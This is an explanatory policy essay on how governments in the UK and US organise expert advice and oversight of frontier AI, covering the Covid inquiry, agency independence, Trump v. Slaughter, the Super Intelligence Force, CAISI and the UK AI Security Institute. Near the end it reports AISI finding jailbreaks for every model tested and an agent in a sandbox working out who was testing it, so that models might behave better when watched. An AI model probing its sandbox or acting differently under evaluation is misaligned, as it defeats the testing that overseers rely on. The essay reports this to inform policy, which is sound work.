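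Ministers did not make their objectives clear, so the scientists had to guess which policies were worth studying. The epidemiologist John Edmunds said that SAGE's modelling sub-group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail in early March 2020. He was not sure such radical measures were politically acceptable, and that doubt was enough to delay the work without a minister forbidding it.

The economic side of the calculation was weaker. The Treasury provided most of the economic analysis, but it had no ready-made model of how a pandemic would affect the economy. In September 2020, when ministers were considering a short "circuit breaker" lockdown, a briefing paper for the Chancellor called it "catastrophic" and advised him to "push back strongly", but did not analyse the economic cost of not having one. In the terms of the hypothetical case, the Chancellor had been told about the £1 billion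 but not the £20 billion. That June, officials had discussed setting up an economic counterpart to SAGE, but they dropped the idea because they thought the Treasury had enough expertise.

Ministers also had trouble with the science. Vallance wrote in his notes that Boris Johnson, then Prime Minister, found relative and absolute risk "almost impossible to understand". Ministers often treated scenarios, which explore what would happen under certain assumptions, as forecasts. When reality turned out differently, the press and some politicians blamed the modellers.

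SAGE's minutes gave a single consensus view and left out minority opinions. Hallett accepted the rationale that ministers could not be expected to judge between competing scientists. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, thought that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would simply ask which one to listen to. But Hallett recommended that future minutes state how confident the group is, explain its uncertainties and set out options.

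In public, ministers made it sound as though the scientists were in charge, using some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 government press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett found that this may have contributed to the abuse that scientists received and that it obscured ministers' accountability for their own decisions. The case for political control depends on that accountability.

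For the first two months, the public could not check the claim either. The government began publishing SAGE papers on 20 March but did not release the minutes of all SAGE's meetings until 29 May. After that, minutes normally came out within two weeks. Vallance, who had started the process that led to publication, agreed that publication should have happened from the beginning. Whitty also thought that publication should be the default, but he worried about naming participants. He himself needed police protection for nine months. The government did not publish the economic advice it received, which made it look as if science were the only consideration.

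The four governments of the United Kingdom used their cabinets differently during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, Johnson's government often sidelined the Cabinet, and in Scotland a small group of ministers held authority. The Welsh Cabinet was fully engaged and decided mostly by consensus. In Northern Ireland, political disputes and the independence of departments weakened coordination.

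The Welsh government was the most collegial but not the quickest to act. It received advice on 5 October 2020 that it needed further restrictions, and it did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Scotland, with its small group, introduced strict local measures quickly that autumn and avoided a nationwide lockdown. Four governments are too few to isolate the effect of cabinet procedure. Scrutiny may be a better reason than speed to involve the whole cabinet.

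The inquiry found that the first lockdown should have begun a week earlier. It cited modelling which suggests that this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by 1 July 2020, though that estimate depends on the model's assumptions. The delay had technical as well as political causes. There was too little testing to show how far the virus had spread, and giving SAGE more power would not have changed that.

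### Political appointees and career managers

In *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), the political scientist David Lewis studied whether it matters who runs agencies. He used grades that President George W. Bush's budget office gave to federal programmes. Agencies and budget examiners together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each programme, producing a score from 0 to 100. Half of the score depended on results, and the rest on the programme's purpose, planning and management.

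Lewis looked at 614 programmes and identified how 242 heads of the bureaus that ran them had got their jobs. About 62% were Senate-confirmed political appointees, 11% were political appointees within the senior civil service, and 25% were career managers.

| | Career managers | Appointees in the senior civil service | Senate-confirmed appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had worked in the bureau before | 71% | 37% | 25% |
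| Average time in the post | 38.3 months | 16.7 months | 20.0 months |
| Average programme score | 69.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 |

Appointees ran programmes with larger budgets, so the raw gap might exist because they get harder jobs. Lewis therefore adjusted for programme type and size, bureau structure, and the politics at the time the programme began. Programmes under appointees still scored 5 to 6 points lower, a noticeable but not enormous gap that is roughly the difference between the 90th and the 95th percentile. Experience in the bureau and longer tenure were associated with better scores, but the appointees' advantages in education and private-sector management were not.

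Programmes whose heads served fixed terms scored 11 to 12 points higher than others. Lewis suggests that some insulation from the president may improve management, although only 7% of his observations involved such heads.

Nobody assigned managers to programmes at random, so unmeasured differences between the programmes could explain part of the gap. The president's budget office awarded the scores, and programmes created under Democratic presidents scored about 3.5 points lower. Lewis argues that any bias would probably have favoured Bush's appointees, which would make the true gap larger. But when he replaced the numerical scores with the office's broad categories, such as "effective" and "adequate", the gap was no longer statistically significant in his full models.

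Gallo and Lewis later compared different kinds of appointee across a larger set of 1,016 programmes in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*. Programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower on performance than those run by other appointees or career professionals. This suggests that a president who wants a political head for a testing agency could limit the loss in performance by choosing someone who knows the work.

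Neither study measured whether managers told politicians unwelcome things. A well-managed agency could still suppress a finding, so the results are more direct evidence about competence than about honesty.

### Whether a president may decide for an agency

Legal scholars dispute whether a president can dictate a decision that Congress gave to someone else. Kagan's article described how Bill Clinton, building on Ronald Reagan's methods, directed agencies' regulatory work and presented it as his own. She argued that when a law gives a decision to an agency official, courts should generally read it as letting the president direct that official. Kovacs objects that this way of reading statutes allowed Kagan to avoid constitutional objections to presidents taking over powers that Congress gave to others.

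Peter Strauss, another law professor, argued that when Congress gives a decision to an agency rather than to the president, the president may only oversee the agency, not make the decision. He compared this to judges, who are used to reviewing other people's decisions without making them themselves.

A law might require the head of a testing centre to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. If the head thinks a model is not safe enough but the president wants it released, on Kagan's view the president could order the head to approve it. On Strauss's view the president could demand an explanation and argue, but the head would still decide.

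The distinction has some practical value even if the president can dismiss the head. Dismissing an official attracts attention, and the president must find a replacement who is willing to sign, whereas an order over the telephone can stay private.

The Supreme Court made such dismissals easier on 29 June 2026 in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about Donald Trump's removal of FTC member Rebecca Slaughter. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional. The Court also overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the same restriction.

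Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove those who exercise it. In a passage that Texas Standard quotes, he wrote that officials remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president has this power. The argument for political control starts from the same premise about accountability, which Roberts's reasoning makes a constitutional rule.

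The three dissenters, including Kagan, replied that the Constitution does not mention removal and that the decision unsettled more than a century of practice. Kagan's dissent conflicts less with her article than it may seem to, because the article was about how to interpret laws Congress had passed, while the majority in *Slaughter* limited what laws Congress can pass.

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, because of its "distinct historical tradition". On the same day, it upheld legal protections for the bank's governors in a separate case. In that narrower ruling, according to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), the Court found that the administration had failed to let the governor Lisa Cook argue her case before Trump fired her.

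The consequences for AI oversight depend on the agency's role. The Court counted writing binding rules, judging cases within the agency and suing companies as executive power. A commission that regulated frontier models would do at least some of this, so the president could probably remove its members at will. An institute that only tested models and gave advice would have a better claim to protection from removal. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may carry no executive power. But his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, which are not much like a testing institute. An agency whose technical findings had legal consequences for developers would have a weaker claim.

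This is awkward given Lewis's results, because Congress may be least able to insulate the agencies with the most power over developers. The Court also left open whether a president can directly dismiss officials whom a department head appointed. The head of a testing unit could be one of those officials.

The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still require Senate confirmation for more posts, or require a supermajority of commissioners to approve an action. These measures could slow an agency down or prevent it from acting at all. The Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers, so a duty to publish technical findings before acting on them may be safer. A president could still overrule the testers, but the public could see what they had found.

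## A body created by the president: the United States

An American president can set up a coordination body without Congress and abolish one just as easily. Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 in a post on Truth Social, his social network. He had ended one of its predecessors on his first day back in office in 2025.

### Coordination bodies from 2018 to 2025

In 2018 the first Trump administration formed the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to coordinate federal research. Its co-chairs came from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research. Commerce, Energy and the intelligence agencies' research arm also had seats, but the Justice Department and Homeland Security did not. The member organisations mostly funded or carried out research, which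 made sense when the main worry was whether the country was investing enough in AI.

Congress gave this work a legal basis in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act required OSTP to run a National AI Initiative Office, which supported the interagency committee much as a secretariat supports a British one. A president cannot repeal the Act but can neglect the office it created. The Act has remained in force through two changes of administration. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) describes a January hearing meant to help the committee reauthorise it. But the Act mainly covers research, standards and training, and it gives nobody power over the release of a dangerous model.

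President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 created the White House AI Council to make sure agencies carried out the order's many tasks. The council brought together more than twenty department heads and senior officials under the deputy chief of staff for policy. The order also used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. When President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the government lost both its main coordinating council for AI and its compulsory source of information about frontier models.

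Trump then relied more on one person, David Sacks, a technology investor whom he made his special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency. The press called Sacks the "AI czar", an informal title for a White House official who coordinates policy on a subject without running a department. According to MeriTalk, Trump also chose Sacks to co-chair the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, who became director of OSTP.

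A czar can call any department head and speak for the president, which is quicker than gathering twenty officials. But when a czar leaves, much of what he knows and has agreed with departments is lost. Sacks had stepped down by October 2026, when Trump gave the informal title to Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence.

### Roles under the June 2026 order

Under Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, some agencies lead, others only advise, and one official decides which models the scheme covers (Federal Register).

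| Task | Who leads or decides | What AI companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Design a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead jointly and consult three other offices. | Nothing |
| Designate covered frontier models | The NSA Director decides. | Nothing |
| Examine a covered model early | The developer chooses whether to give access. | They may give the government up to 30 days with the model before other trusted partners receive it. |
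| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | The Treasury leads and consults the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. | They may join. |
| Prosecute people who use AI to break into systems | The Attorney General sets the priority. | They must obey existing law. |

The NSA helps design the benchmark, and its director then decides which models have passed the threshold. The three agencies therefore don't have to negotiate again over each new model. The Treasury and CISA also have their main influence before anyone applies the benchmark to a particular model. If the threshold is too high, they would have to reopen the design.

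Outsiders cannot check a designation because the benchmark behind it is classified. Developers have little reason to complain now, since a designation leads only to an invitation. If Congress later required covered models to pass a safety test before release, developers would want to know how officials had measured their models, and the government would need an appeal process that protected the classified information.

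Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes it as a directive to speed up the use of advanced AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies. The memorandum also directs the agencies to form closer partnerships with AI companies and protect frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries.

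The memorandum's four headings are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the department's directive on autonomy in weapons, according to New Kerala's *Trump signs major AI directive for national security framework* (2026). The memorandum treats frontier models mainly as equipment for the government to acquire and guard, while the order is mainly concerned with understanding their dangers. The NSA is important to both efforts, so its staff have to assess companies that their colleagues want as partners.

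NSPM-11 also rescinded Biden's AI policy for national security, set out in the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In that memorandum, Biden had made the civilian US AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for developers on voluntary safety testing. The memorandum also required the institute to seek early tests of at least two frontier models and the NSA to develop classified cyber tests.

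### The testing centre's position

The AI Safety Institute became CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it as the industry's main contact for testing, but CAISI leads none of the tasks in the June 2026 order. An instruction from the Commerce Secretary also carries less weight with the NSA or the Treasury than one from the president.

The technical case for this arrangement is reasonable. The order's benchmark is classified and concerns computer attacks, which the NSA has studied for decades with far more staff and money. The case is weaker for biological dangers, where the NSA has no comparable advantage.

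Officials also disagreed about how the centre should be run. In October 2026 a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the plan to move three of its senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Reuters relayed a friendlier account that a senior Commerce official had given The Information, in which Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to manage the centre with him. Both accounts could be true, since Lutnick might have offered to share control because the relationship was already going badly.

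The centre's leadership was unstable over the same period. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, says that the centre hired a director in April who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, the parent institute, then also served as acting director. An acting head with another full-time job can keep a small centre running, but will have less time to argue with the White House about a test result.

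The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why it no longer released safety reports on particular AI systems. The ABC News report compares the centre with the federal road-safety agency, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards. The testing centre cannot set binding standards, so publication was one of its few ways to influence companies and their customers. Some findings would help attackers and should stay secret, which justifies removing details from a report but does not explain why the centre would publish nothing.

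In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics feared that political officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, argued for putting "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. If the centre publishes nothing, critics would have trouble showing whether officials had altered or muted its findings.

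Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. OpenAI, whose models the centre might test, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more support. Being closer to the president could help it get funding, because people in the White House can promote a budget request that the Commerce Department has neglected. But an informal arrangement doesn't guarantee any money. It also leaves unclear who may edit a report. A paragraph in a written agreement between the White House and Commerce could settle that.

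### The accord and the new terminology

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies at the White House, where they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this voluntary agreement, outside auditors assess the safety of AI systems. The executives also promised to meet regularly to set best practices, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Stan notes, and CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) quotes him praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

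By November his administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. Outside audits can be useful, but much depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited. A public board inspects the auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Clayton used to lead, oversees that board. An AI company that picks its own auditor under a voluntary accord could choose a lenient one.

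The accord may still have some legal effect, because the FTC could try to treat a false claim about an audit as deceptive. But a company could avoid that risk by promising less.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*, which ordered agencies to change their terminology in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not laws. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) notes that the new term has no new technical definition. The Marine Corps told its staff that the term covered the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. Its rules on security, privacy and purchasing did not change, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

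CAISI took its new name, abbreviated to CAISSI. The Pentagon's AI office changed its name and logo on 13 November and moved its website, while its existing programmes continued. Agencies can evidently follow a common instruction within weeks when it is simple, comes from the president and takes nothing away from them. Setting up a shared system for reporting AI incidents would be harder, because agencies would have to give up information and perhaps control.

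### Who belongs to the Super Intelligence Force

Clayton had been Director of National Intelligence for only two months when Trump put him in charge of the task force. He had previously been the top federal prosecutor in Manhattan and chairman of the SEC. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office.

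No official text of the task force's charter appears to be public, and accounts of its membership differ. Trump's announcement, reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), lists the four men together as leaders. Hindustan Times, relying on reports about the charter, describes Clayton as chair and the other three as vice chairs. It also names Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as members, and Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as external participants. The shorter lists may include only the leaders.

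Whether Sacks and Rice are members of the task force could matter legally. The Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires advisory groups that include outsiders to hold open meetings and make their papers available, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials. If the outsiders only attend some discussions, the task force can probably meet in private. If they are members in practice, someone could sue for access. Without the charter, it is hard to judge which is the case.

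None of the four leaders comes from Commerce, the Treasury or CISA, although the Treasury and CISA have leading roles under the June order and Commerce contains the testing centre. The NSA is more closely connected to the leaders, because it is part of both Michael's department and the intelligence community that Clayton heads. The task force can invite the other three to its committees, but their officials will then be helping with a plan led by people with other priorities, and they may find it harder to object early.

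The task force reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Susie Wiles held that post when Trump made the announcement, but he replaced her with Stephen Miller from 9 November, as CBS News' *Trump installs Stephen Miller as White House chief of staff* (2026) reports. This was less than four weeks after the task force's first meeting. A chief of staff controls much of what reaches the president, so Clayton now needs the attention of someone best known for immigration policy. But Miller has experience coordinating agencies, as he was also the White House homeland security adviser.

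### The first meeting and the 120 days

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force divided the work among several groups. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* and NDTV describe these groups.

| Work | Led by | What the group is to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response | Michael | Design a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems |
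| Critical infrastructure | Kupor | Work on the protection of essential services |
| Law enforcement and responsibility | Ferguson | Bring together the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| White House accord | Clayton and Cairncross | See that the accord is implemented and keep talking to the laboratories |
| Risk study | Sacks, through the President's science advisers | Assess cyber, biological and model-control risks |

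Ferguson's assignment is easier to understand than Kupor's, because Ferguson already runs an agency that can take companies to court. Kupor's personnel office could help the government hire AI specialists, but it has no particular expertise in power stations or water systems, while CISA deals with their operators regularly. Kupor does know the AI industry, since he was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests heavily in AI, before joining the government.

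Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would handle enforcement against wrongdoing. The Labor Department would handle work on jobs and the economy. The task force thus leaves the agencies' responsibilities largely unchanged.

Cairncross may be the most useful link between the task force and the testers. He co-leads the accord with Clayton and, under the plan reported in October, he and Kratsios would supervise some of CAISSI's senior officials. If an auditor's report under the accord contradicts one of CAISSI's tests, Cairncross could be the first senior official to see both, and he would also be well placed to conceal the disagreement.

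Press accounts of the risk study also differ slightly. Clayton said that Sacks would lead it, while the White House said that the task force had asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report. The two accounts are consistent because Sacks co-chairs the council. The council can have up to 24 members, and *Trump Recruits Tech Titans for AI Advisory Council* lists Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the first thirteen appointees.

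Both men have a personal stake in one of the study's subjects, how strictly the government holds developers responsible for their models. The council could use their knowledge while leaving the chapter on model control and accountability to members without a stake in a frontier developer. Kratsios, the other co-chair, could ask the testing centre for measurements that do not come from the companies.

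The task force has 120 days to produce its own report. The deadline is 12 February 2027 if the period began with the first meeting, or 1 February if it began with Trump's announcement. Hindustan Times reports that the document will cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The science advisers must finish early enough for the task force to use their work, so they have less than four months to assess three large subjects.

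The White House summary of the meeting also said that the task force had formally established the group for 120 days, according to CNA. This could mean that the task force itself will end in February unless Trump extends it. A temporary body can write a report, but it is less suited to running an incident-warning system, which laboratories would still need after February. Michael could keep the system in his department, but other agencies would then need a clear right to see the warnings.

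### The Justice Department's task force

On 5 November, the Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which it had created two days before the president's task force first met. According to Bracewell, the department's task force coordinates cases, recommends enforcement priorities, writes guidance for prosecutors and takes over an earlier AI task force.

The earlier body was the AI Litigation Task Force, which Attorney General Pam Bondi had created in January to challenge state AI laws in court. Her memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quoted Trump's objection to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". ExecutiveGov reports that the new task force inherited the earlier one's open cases and staff. The same body therefore coordinates prosecutions of AI misuse and fights state regulation of AI companies.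 The two jobs are legally compatible, but a state that passed a safety law might be cautious about sharing evidence with a body that could sue to overturn that law.

Eight parts of the Justice Department, including the FBI and the national security, criminal and antitrust divisions, each send a representative. Because the members all work for the same department, Todd Blanche, Bondi's successor, can make them act together more easily than Clayton can with the members of his body.

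By 3 December, the Department of Justice (2026) had announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. A compliance programme is a company's internal system for preventing and detecting crimes. Prosecutors investigating a company consider how well that system worked before they decide whether to bring charges and what penalty to seek.

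Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the department's task force, said that people were safer when companies "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing". Scoping authority might mean limiting what an AI agent can do without human approval. If the agent later helped someone commit fraud, having taken these precautions could improve the company's position with prosecutors.

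This gives companies a legal reason to accept independent testing, without a new Act. The incentive is probably weak for a developer that doesn't expect a criminal investigation, because releasing a dangerous model is not in itself a crime. The announcement refers to other agencies only as "interagency partners", so it is unclear whether the president's task force contributed anything to the guidance.

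### Clayton's case and his critics

Clayton's main argument is about competition. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. He thought falling behind would increase the dangers from America's adversaries, and that leading would make the government better able to deal with them.

The argument has some force in cybersecurity. If American defenders get a powerful model before foreign attackers do, they can find and repair weaknesses first. It applies less well to accidents in American laboratories, since the leading country meets new kinds of failure before anyone has learned to handle them. A government that took the competition seriously might therefore want more testing of its own companies' models, so that the country did not lose its lead because of a preventable disaster.

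Clayton also expects rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and he pointed to the way the SEC and the Federal Reserve manage risk. Both are good examples to follow, but their supervisors do not rely on dialogue alone. A bank answers the Federal Reserve's questions knowing that Federal Reserve examiners can inspect its books and restrict its business. Clayton's task force cannot inspect a model or restrict its release. Under its reported charter, the task force would consider a legal duty for laboratories to notify the government of security breaches. If Congress enacted such a duty, the task force's dialogue with laboratories would be more like a bank supervisor's dialogue with banks.

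For now, the design suits the president's policy. Trump has rejected calls for more regulation, which he believes would hurt America in its competition with China. A task force that looks for ways to use existing powers can start at once and doesn't need his approval for a new regulator. Agencies may find they can already do more than they realised.

Democrats doubt that this is enough. Representative Lori Trahan complained that Congress had not authorised the initiative, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as a public-relations exercise. His question will be easier to answer in February. A working channel for incident reports or a requirement that officials act on them would count as a protection, but a general statement about innovation and safety would not.

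The critics will soon have more influence. Republicans lost control of Congress in the November elections, according to KSL's *Stephen Miller to replace Susie Wiles as White House chief of staff* (2026). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, almost six weeks before the later of the two possible deadlines. Democratic committee chairs will be able to summon witnesses, ask for the charter and try to increase the testing centre's budget. Democrats would need two-thirds of the votes in both chambers to pass a law that Trump opposes. KSL also reports that a burst of executive actions is possible in Trump's last two years, so the task force's recommendations may reach agencies as orders well before Congress can agree on a bill.

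### How far the task force coordinates

Trump's instructions would put the task force near the top of Metcalfe's scale, where a government shares priorities and follows one strategy, but its work up to early December is closer to step 4. The committees let agencies exchange information and consult each other, and the four leaders spoke with one voice when they warned AI companies about delayed reports. The February report will show whether they can also agree on a policy that takes money or authority away from some of them.

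Settling a dispute between members is harder. Clayton cannot order Ferguson to bring a case or tell the Treasury how to run its clearinghouse. Trump, or his chief of staff on his behalf, can intervene, but neither has time to settle every technical disagreement. The uncertainty over who manages CAISSI is also a problem for the higher steps, because a common strategy will be hard to carry out if the White House and Commerce cannot agree on who supervises a small testing centre.

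Trump set the task force's broad agenda, and its leaders then chose the subjects of the risk study. These go beyond the June order's benchmark to include biological dangers and the control of models. In this case, political direction improved the technical agenda. But unless the testers get more money, they may have to study the new subjects with their current staff.

The heads of the technical agencies have little protection. CAISSI had only an acting director in November. The NSA Director, who designates covered models, holds a more prestigious, Senate-confirmed office, but Trump dismissed Timothy Haugh from it in April 2025 without public explanation. A director who wanted to designate a model against the president's wishes would have to take the risk of dismissal seriously.

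Once the NSA Director has designated a model, the developer decides whether to give the government early access and, in most cases, whether to release the model. The task force can recommend changing this arrangement, but until someone makes the change, a worrying test result does not automatically affect a release.

The public may not learn of the result either. The benchmark is classified, and the task force will send its report to Trump, who can decide whether to publish it. The science advisers' study is more likely to become public, because the law on advisory committees applies to their council.

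Trump can privately reject advice from the task force or the testers, and he can probably dismiss all four task force leaders. He has less freedom when an agency wants to punish a company, because the agency must present its evidence to a judge, who can rule against it even if the president supports the case.

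## A committee of ministers beside a technical institute: the United Kingdom

Britain had a government institute testing frontier AI three years before it had a cabinet committee on the subject. Its history begins in 2023, when Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

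In 2023 Rishi Sunak's government created the Frontier AI Taskforce to build a research team that could evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. The taskforce called itself "a start-up inside government" and had 11 partner organisations after 18 weeks. It grew into the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak announced that November at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) suggests why ministers were in a hurry, calling the release of ChatGPT a "Sputnik moment for humanity".

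In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, AISI would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said of AISI's staff, "They are not politicians – nor should they be." He had just ruled out some subjects for their research, which is a reasonable decision for a minister to make, and he made it publicly.

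AISI belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026, when Andy Burnham became Prime Minister and abolished the department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the others. The page on AISI's website where de Zoete and Burnikell published their letter to Burnham at the end of November still placed the institute in DSIT.

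The rest of DSIT's work went elsewhere, with online safety moving to the culture department. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* predicted that the enlarged business department would handle AI regulation and research funding. AISI moved closer to the Prime Minister just as the government spread AI policy across more departments.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, as Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports. Such departures would hurt AISI more than most public bodies, because it can't replace its best testers with generalists from another department. Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake". The government replied that spreading DSIT's functions would put technology at the heart of its economic policy. That may be right for research funding,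 but it has little to do with testing dangerous models.

A less obvious problem is a conflict of interest. The Cabinet Office also took charge of getting the Civil Service to use AI, so the same department now promotes these systems and houses the institute that looks for faults in them. The American defence department has a similar conflict, though there it involves buying weapons.

### What AISI tests, and on what terms

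The AI Security Institute lists cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse and autonomous systems among its current subjects. Dual-use science means research skills that could help cure or cause disease. The work on autonomous systems covers AI that acts harmfully without meaningful human oversight.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023 and published its first overall results, covering two years of work, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarises the findings. Models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in 2023 and about 50% in 2025. AISI's testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting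 round a model's safety rules, took them several hours on a newer generation of models, up from minutes on the previous one.

Those numbers are for models that are now old. AISI had estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had lowered that estimate to under five months, and models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

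The AI Security Institute (AISI) also checks whether its tests can be trusted. In an experiment it described in April 2026, it put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite the testers' countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running it, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of AISI's research timeline. A model that can tell it is being tested might behave better than it would elsewhere, so ministers should be a little careful with reassuring results.

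AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. Developers give it access under voluntary agreements, often before release, and can stop doing so. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

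### The AI Taskforce and Jade Leung

Burnham's AI Taskforce has almost the same name as Sunak's research team of 2023 but does a different job. Burnham set it up in July 2026 inside the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines 10 Downing Street with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve ministers collectively. The Cabinet Office described its task as driving the government's overall AI strategy and unlocking opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation", with no mention of safety.

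A prime ministerial adviser on AI was to support the taskforce. Jade Leung already held that post and, as AISI's chief technology officer, also helped to run the tests. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that she had held both roles since August 2025.

Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced on 23 September that she would become AISI's vice-chair, security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

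Leung's two new posts connect a body that writes strategy to one that tests models. If AISI finds that a model is good at breaking into hospital networks, she can explain the result to the taskforce before it recommends the model to hospitals. She can also tell AISI which questions the taskforce is about to face. This arrangement is probably quicker than sending a report through several layers of officials, and it puts someone responsible for security inside a body whose published purpose is mostly economic.

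The arrangement has weaknesses too. Leung no longer manages AISI's technical work day to day, so over time she will know less about it first-hand. She also has an interest in both bodies, a milder version of the "two hats" problem that Northern Ireland's Chief Medical Officer described to the Covid-19 inquiry. If AISI criticised the taskforce's strategy, she would have helped both to oversee AISI and to advise the taskforce. The link also depends on one person, and when Leung announced her departure from the adviser's job, the Cabinet Office promised a successor only "in due course".

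### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November 2026. Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day and read passages from it to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other parliamentary committees.

Their subject was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable system, which then builds the next. AI companies already use AI to develop new models. The Straits Times quotes De Zoete and Burnikell as saying that the prospect of companies doing this without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They said it was "highly uncertain" how far the process would go.

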